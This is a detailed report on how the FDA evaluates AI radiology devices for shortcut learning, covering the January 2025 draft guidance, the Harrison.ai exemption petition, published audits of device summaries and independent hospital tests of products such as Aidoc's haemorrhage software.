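FDA staff expect more than the regulations state. According to Petrick and colleagues, a central principle is that test data should come from different patients and clinical sites than the training data. Companies can break this rule by accident, for example by putting two of a patient's X-rays in the training set and a third in the test set. The model may then do well on the third because it resembles the other two. Randomly splitting one hospital's data is a subtler error, since it gives only internal validation.

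As a remedy, Petrick and colleagues recommend splitting the data "by site or at least by time", and they count both as external validation. Splitting by time is much weaker for detecting shortcuts, because a hospital's X-rays from 2024 will usually come from the same machines as its X-rays from 2023, with the sickest patients still in the same wards. This report uses a stricter definition, which counts a test on later patients from a hospital that supplied training data as internal validation. When an FDA submission claims external validation, readers may therefore be unable to tell whether the test included any new hospital.

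The test patients should also resemble the people on whom clinicians will use the device. Companies can do this by taking consecutive patients from varied sites, such as academic, community and rural hospitals. Finding enough patients with a rare disease this way takes a long time, so companies often enrich the test set with extra diseased cases. Petrick and colleagues explain that this needn't distort the sensitivity, specificity or AUC if it changes only the share of patients with the disease.

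That condition can fail if the extra cases come from different hospitals than the rest. A company with too few scans of brain bleeds might obtain 200 positive scans from a specialist stroke centre and take its negative scans from ordinary hospitals. The appearance of the stroke centre's scans would then predict a bleed. A model that had learned the same association in training would score well for the wrong reason, as the pooled pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues did. Enrichment within each hospital avoids this. The regulation for combined devices limits enrichment to what is needed to get enough cases in important subgroups, but it doesn't require the extra cases to come from the same hospitals as the rest.

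FDA reviewers look for uneven performance mainly through subgroup analysis. Submissions break results down by demographics such as age, sex and race, by scanner and imaging protocol, and by disease subtype or lesion size. Petrick and colleagues report that this information mostly goes into the labelling. The FDA may base its authorisation decision on it if the company makes a specific claim about a subgroup. Otherwise, the company may simply report each result with its confidence interval, however wide.

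Petrick and colleagues also acknowledge that the main limitation of these analyses is that they "generally require prior knowledge of the important subgroups". This is a minor problem for scanners, because the image file normally records the scanner's model. It is a bigger problem for chest drains, which hospital databases may not record. Petrick and colleagues mention automated methods for finding hidden subgroups, but as research techniques, not as a routine part of submissions.

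They also describe reproducibility studies, which need less guesswork. The company images the same patient or sample again with different equipment and checks whether the output changes. This comes close to the strongest grade of evidence for a shortcut, although a changed output could also mean that the model performs worse on a poorer image. Such studies are easy for pathology slides, which a laboratory can scan repeatedly, and for photographs of skin. They are less common for X-rays and CT scans, where each repeat exposes the patient to more radiation.

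### The draft guidance of January 2025

The FDA has described shortcut learning most directly in a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices issued in January 2025, though the draft doesn't use the word "shortcut". The FDA warns that training can teach a model to recognise features peculiar to certain scanners, sites or groups of patients. In one example, all the diseased patients were imaged on the same instrument. In another, the photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, include a ruler. A model can learn such confounders and make "seemingly accurate (but misleading) predictions based on irrelevant characteristics".

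The FDA also notes that the false associations are especially hard to identify if the same confounders are present in the development data and the validation data. Its recommendations are meant to make this less likely:

- Test data should generally come from different sites than the data used to develop the model, and the company should name the sites.
- One site is generally not enough. At least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems "may be appropriate".
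- The company should describe how the images were acquired, including the equipment and settings such as intensive care.
- Results should be broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment, and by any other confounder that might affect performance.
- Data from outside the United States need a comparison with American patients and medical practice.

Reporting by site would have exposed the pooled pneumonia model. The advice on acquisition conditions is also useful because, if a company records which X-rays come from intensive care, a reviewer can check whether the software does worse on other patients. But three sites are few, and even thirty would not reveal a shortcut based on a medical practice they all share.

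The recommendations also have gaps. Subgroups don't have to be large enough for a statistical test unless the company makes a claim about them. The FDA asks only for an effort to include "reasonable numbers" of patients in each. If a hospital's records lack some characteristic, the company can explain why the information is missing and why its data are adequate without it. These allowances are sensible given the state of hospital records, but they still permit subgroups as small as the ten-patient one described above.

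None of this is binding. In the draft's introduction, the FDA (2025) explains that "should" means something is recommended, not required, though its reviewers may ask a company for additional information. The guidance also isn't final. A year ago, the FDA put finalising it on the "B-list" of second-tier priorities in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it was now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

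### Attempts to exempt radiology software

The US government has twice in recent years considered dropping 510(k) review for some of this software. On 15 January 2021, in its last days, the first Trump administration proposed exempting a range of devices, including AI software. The Biden administration withdrew the plan three months later, and officials said it was "published without adequate scientific support", according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

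The second attempt was the Harrison.ai petition, which covered all four radiology types in the table above. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the FDA received the petition in October 2025, published it on 29 December and took comments until late February. The FDA refused it in a letter of 1 April 2026, before the final order of September.

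The letter gives rare details of the review process. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA looked at every device cleared over several years under one of its product codes for detection or diagnosis software, and that it had put every one of those submissions on hold at some point. The reasons always included deficiencies in the company's performance testing or results, and many of the companies had earlier authorisations for similar products.

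This is good evidence that FDA reviewers find faults that experienced companies have missed, but weaker evidence that they find shortcuts. A deficiency in testing could mean too few patients or an unreliable reference diagnosis, and a reviewer can ask for a better test without suspecting that the model relies on a particular cue.

The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change to the software made it less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy. Shortcuts are hard to notice for the same reason, because a radiologist who sees a plausible mark on a scan usually can't immediately check whether it is correct, let alone find out why the software made it.

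### The European Union

AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that Harrison.ai's petition contrasted the American system with Europe's, arguing that the US route is burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing AI, so manufacturers offer a narrower range of functions in the United States. Harrison.ai had an interest in the outcome, but the two systems do differ. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies assess most diagnostic software before it can carry the CE mark required for sale. EU medical device law sets general requirements for clinical evidence but, unlike the FDA's special controls, does not list tests for each type of radiology software.

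Petrick and colleagues cite a survey of 100 AI products with a European CE mark, in which only 36 had peer-reviewed information on performance. Manufacturers may have given notified bodies, which assess products for the mark, more evidence than they published.

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems, among other duties, to use representative training and test data and to examine the data for bias. But an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). For now, a manufacturer in Europe has to satisfy only the general device rules.

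### Which requirements could expose a shortcut?

Several of the American requirements could reveal a shortcut, depending on the cue and on how thoroughly the company applies them.

| Requirement | Status | Shortcuts it could expose | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data from new hospitals | Recommended in the draft guidance | Laboratory stains, lettering and other local marks | The cue results from medical practice that the hospitals share |
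| Results for each site | Recommended in the draft guidance | Recognising a hospital where the disease is common | The cue also works within each hospital |
| Results for each scanner | Expected under the four radiology regulations, which give imaging equipment as an example | Using the scanner to predict disease | Few patients were imaged on some of the scanners |
| Results for other confounders | Required by the four radiology regulations | Chest drains, portable machines and similar cues | Nobody thought of the cue or recorded it |
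| Variation due to the camera and its user | Required for retinal screening | Dependence on a particular camera | The cue is in the patient, not the camera |

The last of these is the closest to a direct test, provided the company photographs the same eyes with more than one camera. If it photographs different patients with each camera, the result is only another subgroup analysis.

None of the five regulations requires a company to alter or remove a suspected cue and measure how the output changes. The FDA comes closest in its draft recommendations on validation, where it suggests reproducibility studies "when feasible, and appropriate" and checks on how foreseeable changes in the input affect the model's output. A company could meet the second recommendation by testing blurred or noisy images, without covering up a suspected cue such as a chest drain. A reviewer who suspected a particular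 shortcut could ask for a direct test during the review, but the regulations don't prompt reviewers to do so.

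## What do the public records show was tested?

When the FDA's public summaries describe a test, the company usually ran it on stored patient data. Many summaries leave out how many hospitals supplied the data, and most leave out how accuracy varied between groups of patients. Several research teams have audited these summaries by going through the FDA's list of AI devices and noting which tests each linked document described. None of the teams reported checking whether companies had tested for shortcuts, but they did count some tests that could reveal one, such as testing at several hospitals.

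### Stored data and new patients

*Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) summarises the team's 2021 audit of the 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between January 2015 and December 2020. The companies had tested 126 of them only retrospectively, on data collected before the device was in use. None of the 54 devices that the team rated as high risk had been tested prospectively, which the team defined as collecting and evaluating the data while the device is in use.

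Later audits cover more devices, but much of the information is missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices authorised between September 1995 and July 2023. Only 305 had information on whether the company's data were retrospective or prospective. The data were retrospective for 252 of these devices, prospective for 49 and a mixture for four.

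Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered 903 devices listed up to August 2024. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505, said they had done none for 218, and did not say either way for 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective and 53 were prospective, including 12 randomised trials. For the other 259, the summaries did not give the design.

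The lowest count comes from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They looked on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, for trials linked to the 1,357 devices authorised up to December 2025. They describe 34 devices as linked to prospective trials, although they class four of the 34 trials as retrospective in their breakdown. Most of the trials measured diagnostic accuracy, and only three measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival.

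This count covers only registered trials, so it is a poor guide to testing before sale. The team found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, and a company that tests its software on stored scans usually doesn't need to register a trial. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial. But *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) had already reported prospective tests for 33 of 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024.

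A prospective test of pneumothorax software in an emergency department would include mostly patients without a chest drain, but a company could assemble a similar group from an archive by selecting X-rays that staff took on arrival. Knowing that a test was retrospective is therefore not enough to tell whether it would have missed a shortcut.

### Number of hospitals

Wu's team found no report of a multi-site test for 93 of the 130 devices. The summaries listed one site for four of the 93 and gave no number for the other 89, so some of those 89 may have been tested at more than one hospital. For the remaining 37 devices, the summaries listed two sites for eight and at least three for 29.

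In the audit by Lin and colleagues, 127 of 691 summaries (18%) gave the number of sites. Among these, the median was four sites, and the middle half ranged from two to seven. The median for the other devices may be lower, since a company that tested at many hospitals has more reason to report the number.

A multi-site test may not be external validation, because the test hospitals may also have supplied training data. Neither team reported how many had. For example, Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia model on pooled data from two hospitals. An auditor would have counted that test as multi-site, although both hospitals had supplied training data.

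Test sets were typically small. Both audits found a median of 300 patients among devices whose summaries gave a sample size, and more than half of the summaries in the later audit gave none. But 300 patients can be enough to find a large weakness. For example, if 30 of them had a pneumothorax but no chest drain, and the device detected 60% of those cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group would be about 42% to 75%, entirely below the common 80% goal.

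### Results for groups of patients

Subgroup results are rare in the summaries, though they have become more common. Wu and colleagues found results by demographic group, such as sex or race, for 17 of 130 devices. In the larger audit by Windecker and colleagues, 145 of the 505 clinical studies had information on sex subgroups and 117 on age subgroups.

Lin's team counted a summary as having a "bias assessment" if it reported results separately by race or ethnicity, sex, age or another factor. Of 691 summaries, 60 had one. The share with an assessment rose from 2.5% of devices authorised before 2021 to 19.3% of those authorised from 2021 onwards. Sex was covered in 49 assessments, age in 37, race or ethnicity in 17, body mass index in five, and diabetes and skin tone in one each. The published breakdown has no entry for scanner, hospital or treatment, the usual sources of the shortcuts researchers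 have demonstrated.

Petrick and colleagues say that most subgroup information goes in the devices' labelling, so some of the missing results may be there. An auditor who reads only the summary could miss them.

### Software alone or with a clinician

Sivakumar's team found tests with a human user for only 56 of the 717 radiology devices (8%). They argue that this is a serious gap because clinicians use most of these products. However, the FDA doesn't require a reader study for triage software or programs that only process images, so its rules would produce a low figure.

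*Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (Yuba and Iwasaki, 2022) compared 45 triage, detection and diagnosis devices authorised in the United States with 12 authorised in Japan, as of June 2021.

| Evidence for authorisation | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone test | 35 | 9 |
| Reader study | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 45 | 12 |
| Prospective study (also counted above) | 3 | 0 |

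All 31 American triage devices had standalone tests. The other four devices in that row were updates to products the FDA had already authorised. New detection and diagnosis products all fell under "reader study", a category that Yuba and Iwasaki use loosely. It includes the eye disease screening products IDx-DR and EyeArt, whose prospective studies measured the software's own accuracy. The studies of fracture and breast cancer software fit the usual definition: an average of about 19 clinicians read stored images.

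Japan had no triage devices, and devices of the same type were not always tested the same way. The clearest contrast was in software that finds polyps during a colonoscopy. The American product, GI Genius, had a randomised trial of 685 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. Japan authorised six colonoscopy products based on standalone tests with stored images or video.

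Yuba and Iwasaki attribute the difference to medical practice. American doctors tend to remove every polyp they find, so software that finds extra harmless ones leads to more procedures. Japanese doctors first judge whether a polyp looks dangerous and may leave a small one in place. In this account, regulators chose a test to suit how doctors would use the product. Neither type of test checks whether the software relies on a shortcut.

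### Why the percentages differ

The table lists the comparable American figures. Each percentage is a share of all devices in the audit, and a dash means the published results give no comparable total.

| Audit | Devices | Authorised up to | Prospective test | Number of sites given | Results for patient subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130 | December 2020 | 4 (3%) | 41 (32%) | 17 (13%) |
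| Yuba and Iwasaki | 45 | June 2021 | 3 (7%) | – | – |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | July 2023 | 53 (8%) | 127 (18%) | 60 (9%) |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717, all radiology | June 2024 | 33 (5%) | – | – |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | 53 (6%) | – | 145 (16%), by sex |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | December 2025 | 30 (2%), registered trials only | – | 9 (1%), registered trials only |

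The reported share of prospective studies depends heavily on the denominator. In Windecker's audit, the 53 prospective studies amount to 6% of all devices, 10% of devices with a reported study, and 22% of studies whose design is known. Only the last percentage excludes all devices whose study design is unknown.

The teams also defined "prospective" differently. Wu's team counted a test as prospective if it took place while the device was in use. According to the trade publication G2 Intelligence, another audit, by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, also counted any study that collected its data after the study began. A trial that recruits new patients to test an unreleased product would meet this broader definition but might not meet Wu's.

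The term "clinical" is just as ambiguous. Chouffani El Fassi's team counted any test on real patient data as clinical validation, so a standalone test on stored scans would qualify. Sivakumar's team must have used a narrower definition, because only 15 of their 33 prospective tests also counted as clinical. That team found clinical testing for 208 of 717 radiology devices, or 29%, while Windecker's team found a clinical performance study for 56% of devices across all specialties.

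The mix of specialties can't explain that gap. Windecker's audit included 692 radiology devices and 211 others. If 29% of the radiology devices and all the others had a clinical study, the total would be about 412, well short of the 505 the team counted. The two teams must have classified some of the same kinds of evidence differently.

Device types explain other differences. Many radiology products only process images or take measurements, and the special controls for ordinary image-processing software don't require an accuracy test. Lin's team found a sensitivity figure in only 24% of summaries across all types of AI device, whereas all 31 American triage devices in Yuba and Iwasaki's audit had a published sensitivity and specificity. The audit slightly overstates how often these figures are published for triage devices, because it excluded two whose summaries contained too little information,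 but the difference is still large.

Finally, most of these audits count authorisations, and one product can have several. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, traced 567 authorisations to 416 distinct devices. A summary for an updated product may leave out a test the company ran on the original. For example, the maker of IDx-DR did not repeat its performance study when it added a training mode and changed the user interface. An auditor who read only the summary of that update would find no new accuracy test, though the original product had a prospective study of 900 patients.

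### Three models tested at each other's hospitals

Wu's team added an experiment to their 2021 audit to show what testing at a single hospital can miss. They trained three research models, none of them an authorised device, to detect a pneumothorax on chest X-rays. They trained each model on data from one hospital (Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, or NIH) and tested it on patients from the other two.

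The NIH model did well on new patients from NIH but much worse at the other two hospitals. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021) reports that the Stanford model was almost 10% less accurate elsewhere. Members of the same group repeated the experiment in 2024 with the same three hospitals and published all the AUCs.

| Training hospital | Tested at Stanford | Tested in Boston | Tested at NIH |
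|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.851 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| Boston | 0.799 | 0.879 | 0.782 |
| NIH | 0.727 | 0.645 | 0.848 |

Every model scored highest at its own hospital, but the drop at other hospitals varied widely. The Stanford model's score fell by at most 0.03, while the NIH model's fell by 0.20 in Boston. A company that tested the Stanford model at one new hospital would have found only a small drop.

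These results show a site effect but not its cause, because the hospitals differed in their patients, X-ray machines and how they reported disease. A model trained at NIH could well have learned to identify pneumothorax from chest drains, which are common in that hospital's pneumothorax cases, but the Stanford group did not report separate results for X-rays with and without drains.

Wu and colleagues also compared results for white and Black patients in Boston. The difference in AUC was 0.024 for the model trained in Boston, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. All three models were tested on the same Boston patients, so the training data must have contributed to the larger gaps. Harder-to-read X-rays in one group can't fully explain them. The group attributes the falls in accuracy to differences in patient demographics between hospitals. The racial gaps fit that explanation, but the experiment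 did not separate the effect of demographics from the effects of scanners, treatment or labels.

In 2024 the group retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from a new hospital. AUC rose by an average of 0.075 at the new hospital but fell by 0.176 at the original one. The NIH model's AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.883 in Boston but fell from 0.835 to 0.691 at NIH. The models may have stopped relying on one hospital's cues and started relying on another's. They may also have adapted to different labels or lost some of what they had learned, which often happens when developers retrain a neural network on new data alone.

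Authorised products may lose less accuracy than these models, or more. Yuba and Iwasaki list four American triage devices for pneumothorax, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in their premarket tests. The research models scored below 0.88 even at their own hospitals. The products may be better, or their test sets of 300 to 888 X-rays may have contained easier cases. Readers can't tell from the published AUCs alone which explanation is right, or how many of the patients with a pneumothorax already had a drain.

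### Tests for shortcuts

No audit has a category for tests in which a company changed or removed a suspected cue, and none reports counting comparisons of patients with and without a particular treatment. According to PharmaNewsIntel's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities*, Wu's team did record whether companies reported accuracy by disease subtype. Those results could expose a model that does well only on obvious cases. But a chest drain is a treatment, so a breakdown by type or size of pneumothorax could still miss a model's reliance on drains.

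The closest example in the audits is THINQ, a CorticoMetrics product that analyses brain scans. Lin's team quotes its summary as an example of a safety assessment. CorticoMetrics compared the software's results with expert-labelled images and checked reproducibility with "test-retest image data", meaning repeated scans of the same people. The quoted description doesn't specify whether the repeats came from the same scanner. Using different scanners would be close to a direct test of whether the scanner affects the output, while using the same one would measure only random variation.

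Other summaries may contain similar tests that nobody has counted. Auditors looking for shortcut tests would have to reread the summaries for different details: results by scanner, the share of patients already under treatment, repeated scans on different machines, and whether the diseased and healthy patients came from the same hospitals. Until then, the lack of recorded shortcut tests partly reflects what auditors chose to count.

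### Untested or unpublished?

The main objection to the audits is that they measure what companies published, and companies may have tested much more than that. Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute made this case in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in September 2025. Their preprint, *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, distinguishes how rigorously a company validated its device from how much of that validation outsiders can see. When a summary leaves out the number of hospitals, a reader may conclude that the company tested at only one. Diab and Lotter argue that many criticisms of the FDA rest on this kind of inference.

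They also argue that outsiders can't work out the FDA's standards from its published rules. The agency keeps its framework flexible, and each type of device has acquired its own expectations, many of them unwritten. Diab and Lotter learned these while developing several cleared devices. Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* quotes their account of the most important one, that validation data should come from "multiple clinical sites that were not involved with AI model training". The FDA also expects the patients in that data to be demographically similar to those the device will be used on.

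Diab and Lotter use measurement software as an example of how much testing the public record may leave out. FDA guidance implies that some of these products could qualify with tests on artificial objects (phantoms). Diab and Lotter suspect that nearly all the AI products of this type were tested on patient data anyway, even where the summary doesn't mention it. They add that companies disclose less with each later 510(k) for a modified product, as the IDx-DR update illustrates.

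Several of the auditors accept part of this argument. Windecker's team acknowledges that companies may have given the FDA evidence that the agency never published, and Abulibdeh and colleagues write that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean oversight was poor. MedCity News' *FDA-cleared AI devices lack critical information on performance, equity* notes that the FDA may have the missing site numbers, but clinicians and hospitals choosing a product can't see them.

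FDA sources also support Diab and Lotter. Both Petrick and colleagues and the January 2025 draft guidance recommend testing at new sites. Reviewers often put submissions on hold over performance testing, according to the agency's reply to Harrison.ai's petition, so they are unlikely to accept one that doesn't describe its test data.

But an expectation is weaker evidence than a record of what companies did. Petrick and colleagues also accept a split by time, so a company can test on later patients from a hospital that supplied its training data. Wu's team found four devices with only one test site. In Lin's audit, at least a quarter of the devices with a known number of sites had two or fewer. Some of these products are old, and the FDA may have become stricter since.

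Diab and Lotter's work on cleared devices gives them knowledge that most auditors lack, but also an interest in the reputation of the review process. Outsiders can't check their claim about test sites because the FDA doesn't publish full submissions. Still, some of their proposals would demand more of manufacturers. They want the FDA to require prospective studies for software that interprets radiology images autonomously, and reader studies for all AI that removes noise from images or reconstructs them. The auditors have interests too, since some members of Wu's team were developing medical AI.

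In the audit of 130 devices, companies reported testing 37 at more than one site and four at a single site. The number of sites is missing for the other 89, so the multi-site share could be anywhere from 28%, if all 89 were tested at one site, to 97%, if all were tested at several. Diab and Lotter's account makes the upper part of that range more plausible, at least for recent products, but it can't establish the actual figure.

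Even if the figure were 97%, we would still know little about shortcuts, because tests at more hospitals can miss a cue such as a chest drain. Diab and Lotter propose a mandatory reporting checklist for 510(k) summaries and a third-party database of validation results. The checklist would help with shortcuts if it required companies to list the confounders they considered, with the number of patients and the accuracy for each.

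## How accurate are cleared devices at new hospitals?

In most published tests at independent hospitals, cleared triage devices found a smaller share of diseased patients than their manufacturers had reported to the FDA. The shortfall ranged from about 1 to 37 percentage points. Specificity was usually about as high as reported, and a few devices matched or beat their premarket figures. Much of the evidence concerns one company, Aidoc. Several hospitals have tested its software for detecting brain haemorrhage and neck fractures.

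Lower accuracy at a new hospital is only the weakest grade of evidence for a shortcut.

### Brain haemorrhage

The FDA cleared Aidoc's haemorrhage triage software in August 2018. Aidoc had tested it on 198 stored head CT scans from three sites and found a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 92.3%, according to the public summary (republished by the consultancy Innolitics, 2018).

In the newest independent test, from Geneva, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran the software on 2,153 emergency scans over three months and kept its output from the radiologists (*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*). The software found 278 of 331 haemorrhages, a sensitivity of 84.0%, with a specificity of 94.4%. The residents on duty, who wrote the first report on each scan, had a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 99.6%. The software caught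 six of the 12 haemorrhages that the residents missed, but raised 101 false alerts.

Pedrini and colleagues list five other studies of the same software, with sensitivities of 68.2%, 73%, 82.1%, 87.2% and 92.3%. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* adds a prospective study by Savage and colleagues, who collected 9,954 scans at one centre and measured a sensitivity of 87.8%. All seven sensitivities are below the premarket 93.6%, though the highest is close enough to count as a match. All seven specificities, from 93.9% to 97.7%, are above the premarket figure.

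Savage and colleagues also checked whether the software saved time. In Aidoc's premarket study, summarized by the FDA, alerts arrived after an average of 4.5 minutes, while radiologists working without them opened the scan after 72.6 minutes. In Savage's study, finished reports took about two and a half hours with or without the software. The studies measured different things, since a radiologist can look at a scan early and still report it late. But the alerts could save a hospital the 68-minute difference in the premarket study only if somebody acted on them at once.

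Differences in the patients could explain part of the lower sensitivity in Geneva. The software there found 95.2% of haemorrhages with bleeding at several sites in the head but 69.2% of those with a single site, and 57% of the cases had several. At those rates, Aidoc's premarket sensitivity of 93.6% would require 94% of the test's cases to have had several sites, which is hard to believe. However, the premarket test was small, and its confidence interval reaches down to 86.6%, which would require only 67%. A somewhat easier set of patients and some luck could together account for the gap.

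RAPID ICH, a competing cleared product, had the opposite problem in Denmark. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.0 on 844 emergency scans. Sensitivity was 87.3%, close to the 89.9% in the FDA clearance, but specificity was 74.0%, compared with 94.3% in the clearance. Of the software's 258 alerts, 203 were false. A first-year resident who read the same scans had a specificity of 90.8%.

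The current version may be much better. Antulov and colleagues cite premarket figures of 96.8% and 100% for version 3.0, and a later study that measured 96.2% and 99.5%. About 11% of the scans in that study showed a haemorrhage, which is realistic for an emergency department. The Danish team could not compare the versions on its own scans, because a hospital can't run two versions of the product at once.

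### Neck fractures

The results for Aidoc's neck fracture software vary more. The FDA cleared it in May 2019 with Aidoc's haemorrhage software as its predicate. The predicate for the haemorrhage software was Viz.ai's ContaCT, which detects blocked arteries in stroke patients, so each product was compared with one that detects a different condition. The summary that Innolitics (2019) reproduces describes the two Aidoc products as identical except for the images used to train them. That comparison could not show how well the new product finds fractures. The public evidence for its accuracy was a test on 186 scans from three sites, with a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of 88.6%.

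Three American hospital groups have since published very different sensitivities:

- At Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, Small, Osler and colleagues (2021), in *CT Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, measured 76% on 665 scans.
- At the University of Wisconsin, Voter, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, measured 54.9% on 1,904 scans. The software found 67 of 122 fractures.
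- A University of Washington team measured 88.9% on 2,653 scans, according to a summary by Aidoc. The software found 96 of 108 fractures. The team's earlier conference abstract, in the ARRS (2024) proceedings, has 90 of 108, or 83.3%.

Voter's Wisconsin group also reported the best haemorrhage result, 92.3%, so it probably didn't just test Aidoc's software more harshly than others did. The studies' different definitions of a fracture may matter more. The Wisconsin study counted old fractures, which the software missed more often, while the Washington study counted only acute ones. The Lahey team counted both but included only patients who had an MRI within 48 hours of the CT. These patients were not typical, because doctors there order an MRI when they still suspect an injury after a normal CT or need to assess the damage from a fracture.

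The Lahey paper also describes a much larger test by Aidoc that the FDA summary doesn't mention. It covered about 8,000 scans from 47 sites and found a sensitivity of 95.8% and a specificity of 98.5%. This supports Diab and Lotter's argument that companies test more than the public record shows. But the larger test predicted the sensitivity at Lahey or Wisconsin no better than the small one did. Some of its 47 sites may also have been among the 83 that supplied training data, in which case part of the test was internal validation.

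New papers on cleared devices don't always add evidence. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 91.9% for a competing fracture product, CINA-CSpine, on 328 scans. The company's FDA submission also used 328 scans, according to Innolitics, so the paper probably describes the same premarket test.

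### Blocked arteries in stroke

Stroke triage software looks for a large-vessel occlusion, a clot that blocks one of the brain's main arteries. In *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Triage*, Kunst and colleagues (2023) evaluated two FDA-authorised products, each at a different stroke centre, and compared the results with the figures in the manufacturers' instructions.

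One product had a sensitivity of 85.3% for clots in the largest arteries, below the manufacturer's 97%. The other reached 90.7%, slightly above its manufacturer's 87.8%, and its specificity was also higher. These figures depend heavily on which arteries are included. When Kunst and colleagues added the next branches of the middle cerebral artery, sensitivity fell to 68.5% and 76.4%. It was about 60% for both products when all the arteries near the base of the brain were included. The software and scans were the same each time, so a buyer who reads "sensitivity for large-vessel occlusion" needs to know which vessels the tester included.

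At the first centre, 79 of 704 scans also produced no result, as did 20 of 642 at the second. A sensitivity calculated only on processed scans excludes these patients. Small and colleagues also got no result for 162 scans, nearly all imported from other hospitals, but expected this to happen less often once a hospital had properly installed the software.

Premarket tests of stroke software can be smaller than these hospital studies. The premarket test of Aidoc's stroke product, for example, used 383 scans from three centres, according to Innolitics.

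### Chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs

The best independent studies of these products compare several systems on the same images, so differences between patients can't explain differences in the systems' results.

*Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease, Pneumothorax, and Pleural Effusion* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested four products with a European CE mark on X-rays from 2,040 patients at Danish hospitals. Sensitivity for pneumothorax was 63–90%, with a specificity of at least 98%. For airspace disease, which includes pneumonia, sensitivity was 72–91% and specificity 62–86%. False alarms were more common in patients with several abnormalities. Specificity for airspace disease was 85–96% on X-rays that were normal or had one finding, but 27–69% on those with four or more. A test set made up of clear-cut pneumonias and normal lungs would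 not reveal this weakness.

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee and colleagues, 2021) found a similar spread using photographs from 23,724 American veterans who attended diabetic eye screening in Seattle and Atlanta. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. One of the seven systems had FDA authorisation, but the paper doesn't link names to results, so readers can't compare that system's results with the figures in its FDA summary. Other tests of eye software concentrate on a few brands. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* (Chen, Geevarghese and colleagues, 2024) found 37 prospective studies covering 27 models, with several studies each for products such as EyeArt and IDx-DR.

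The mammography evidence is harder to compare with FDA figures. *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation* (Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies up to December 2020. Of 25 candidate studies, 12 were internal validations. The other 13, ten of them on commercial products, reported AUCs between 0.66 and 0.97 for software working alone. Only two of the 13 used regional cancer registries to find cancers that screening had missed. Later large trials, such as Sweden's MASAI trial with more than 100,000 women, compare ways of organising mammogram reading and don't measure how accurate the software is alone.

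### Independent results beside the companies' figures

The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets for five of the independent tests and for Aidoc's premarket tests. The intervals for the University of Washington were calculated from its patient counts.

| Product and status | Tested by | Cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Company's figures (sensitivity; specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
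| Aidoc haemorrhage, cleared 2018 | Pedrini and colleagues, Geneva | 2,153 | 84.0% (79.7–87.5) | 94.4% (93.2–95.4) | 93.6% (86.6–97.6); 92.3% (85.4–96.6) |
| Aidoc haemorrhage | Savage and colleagues, one centre | 9,954 in the whole study | 87.8% | 94.3% | As above |
| RAPID ICH 1.0, cleared | Antulov and colleagues, Denmark | 844 | 87.3% (76.5–94.4) | 74.0% (70.8–77.1) | 89.9%; 94.3% |
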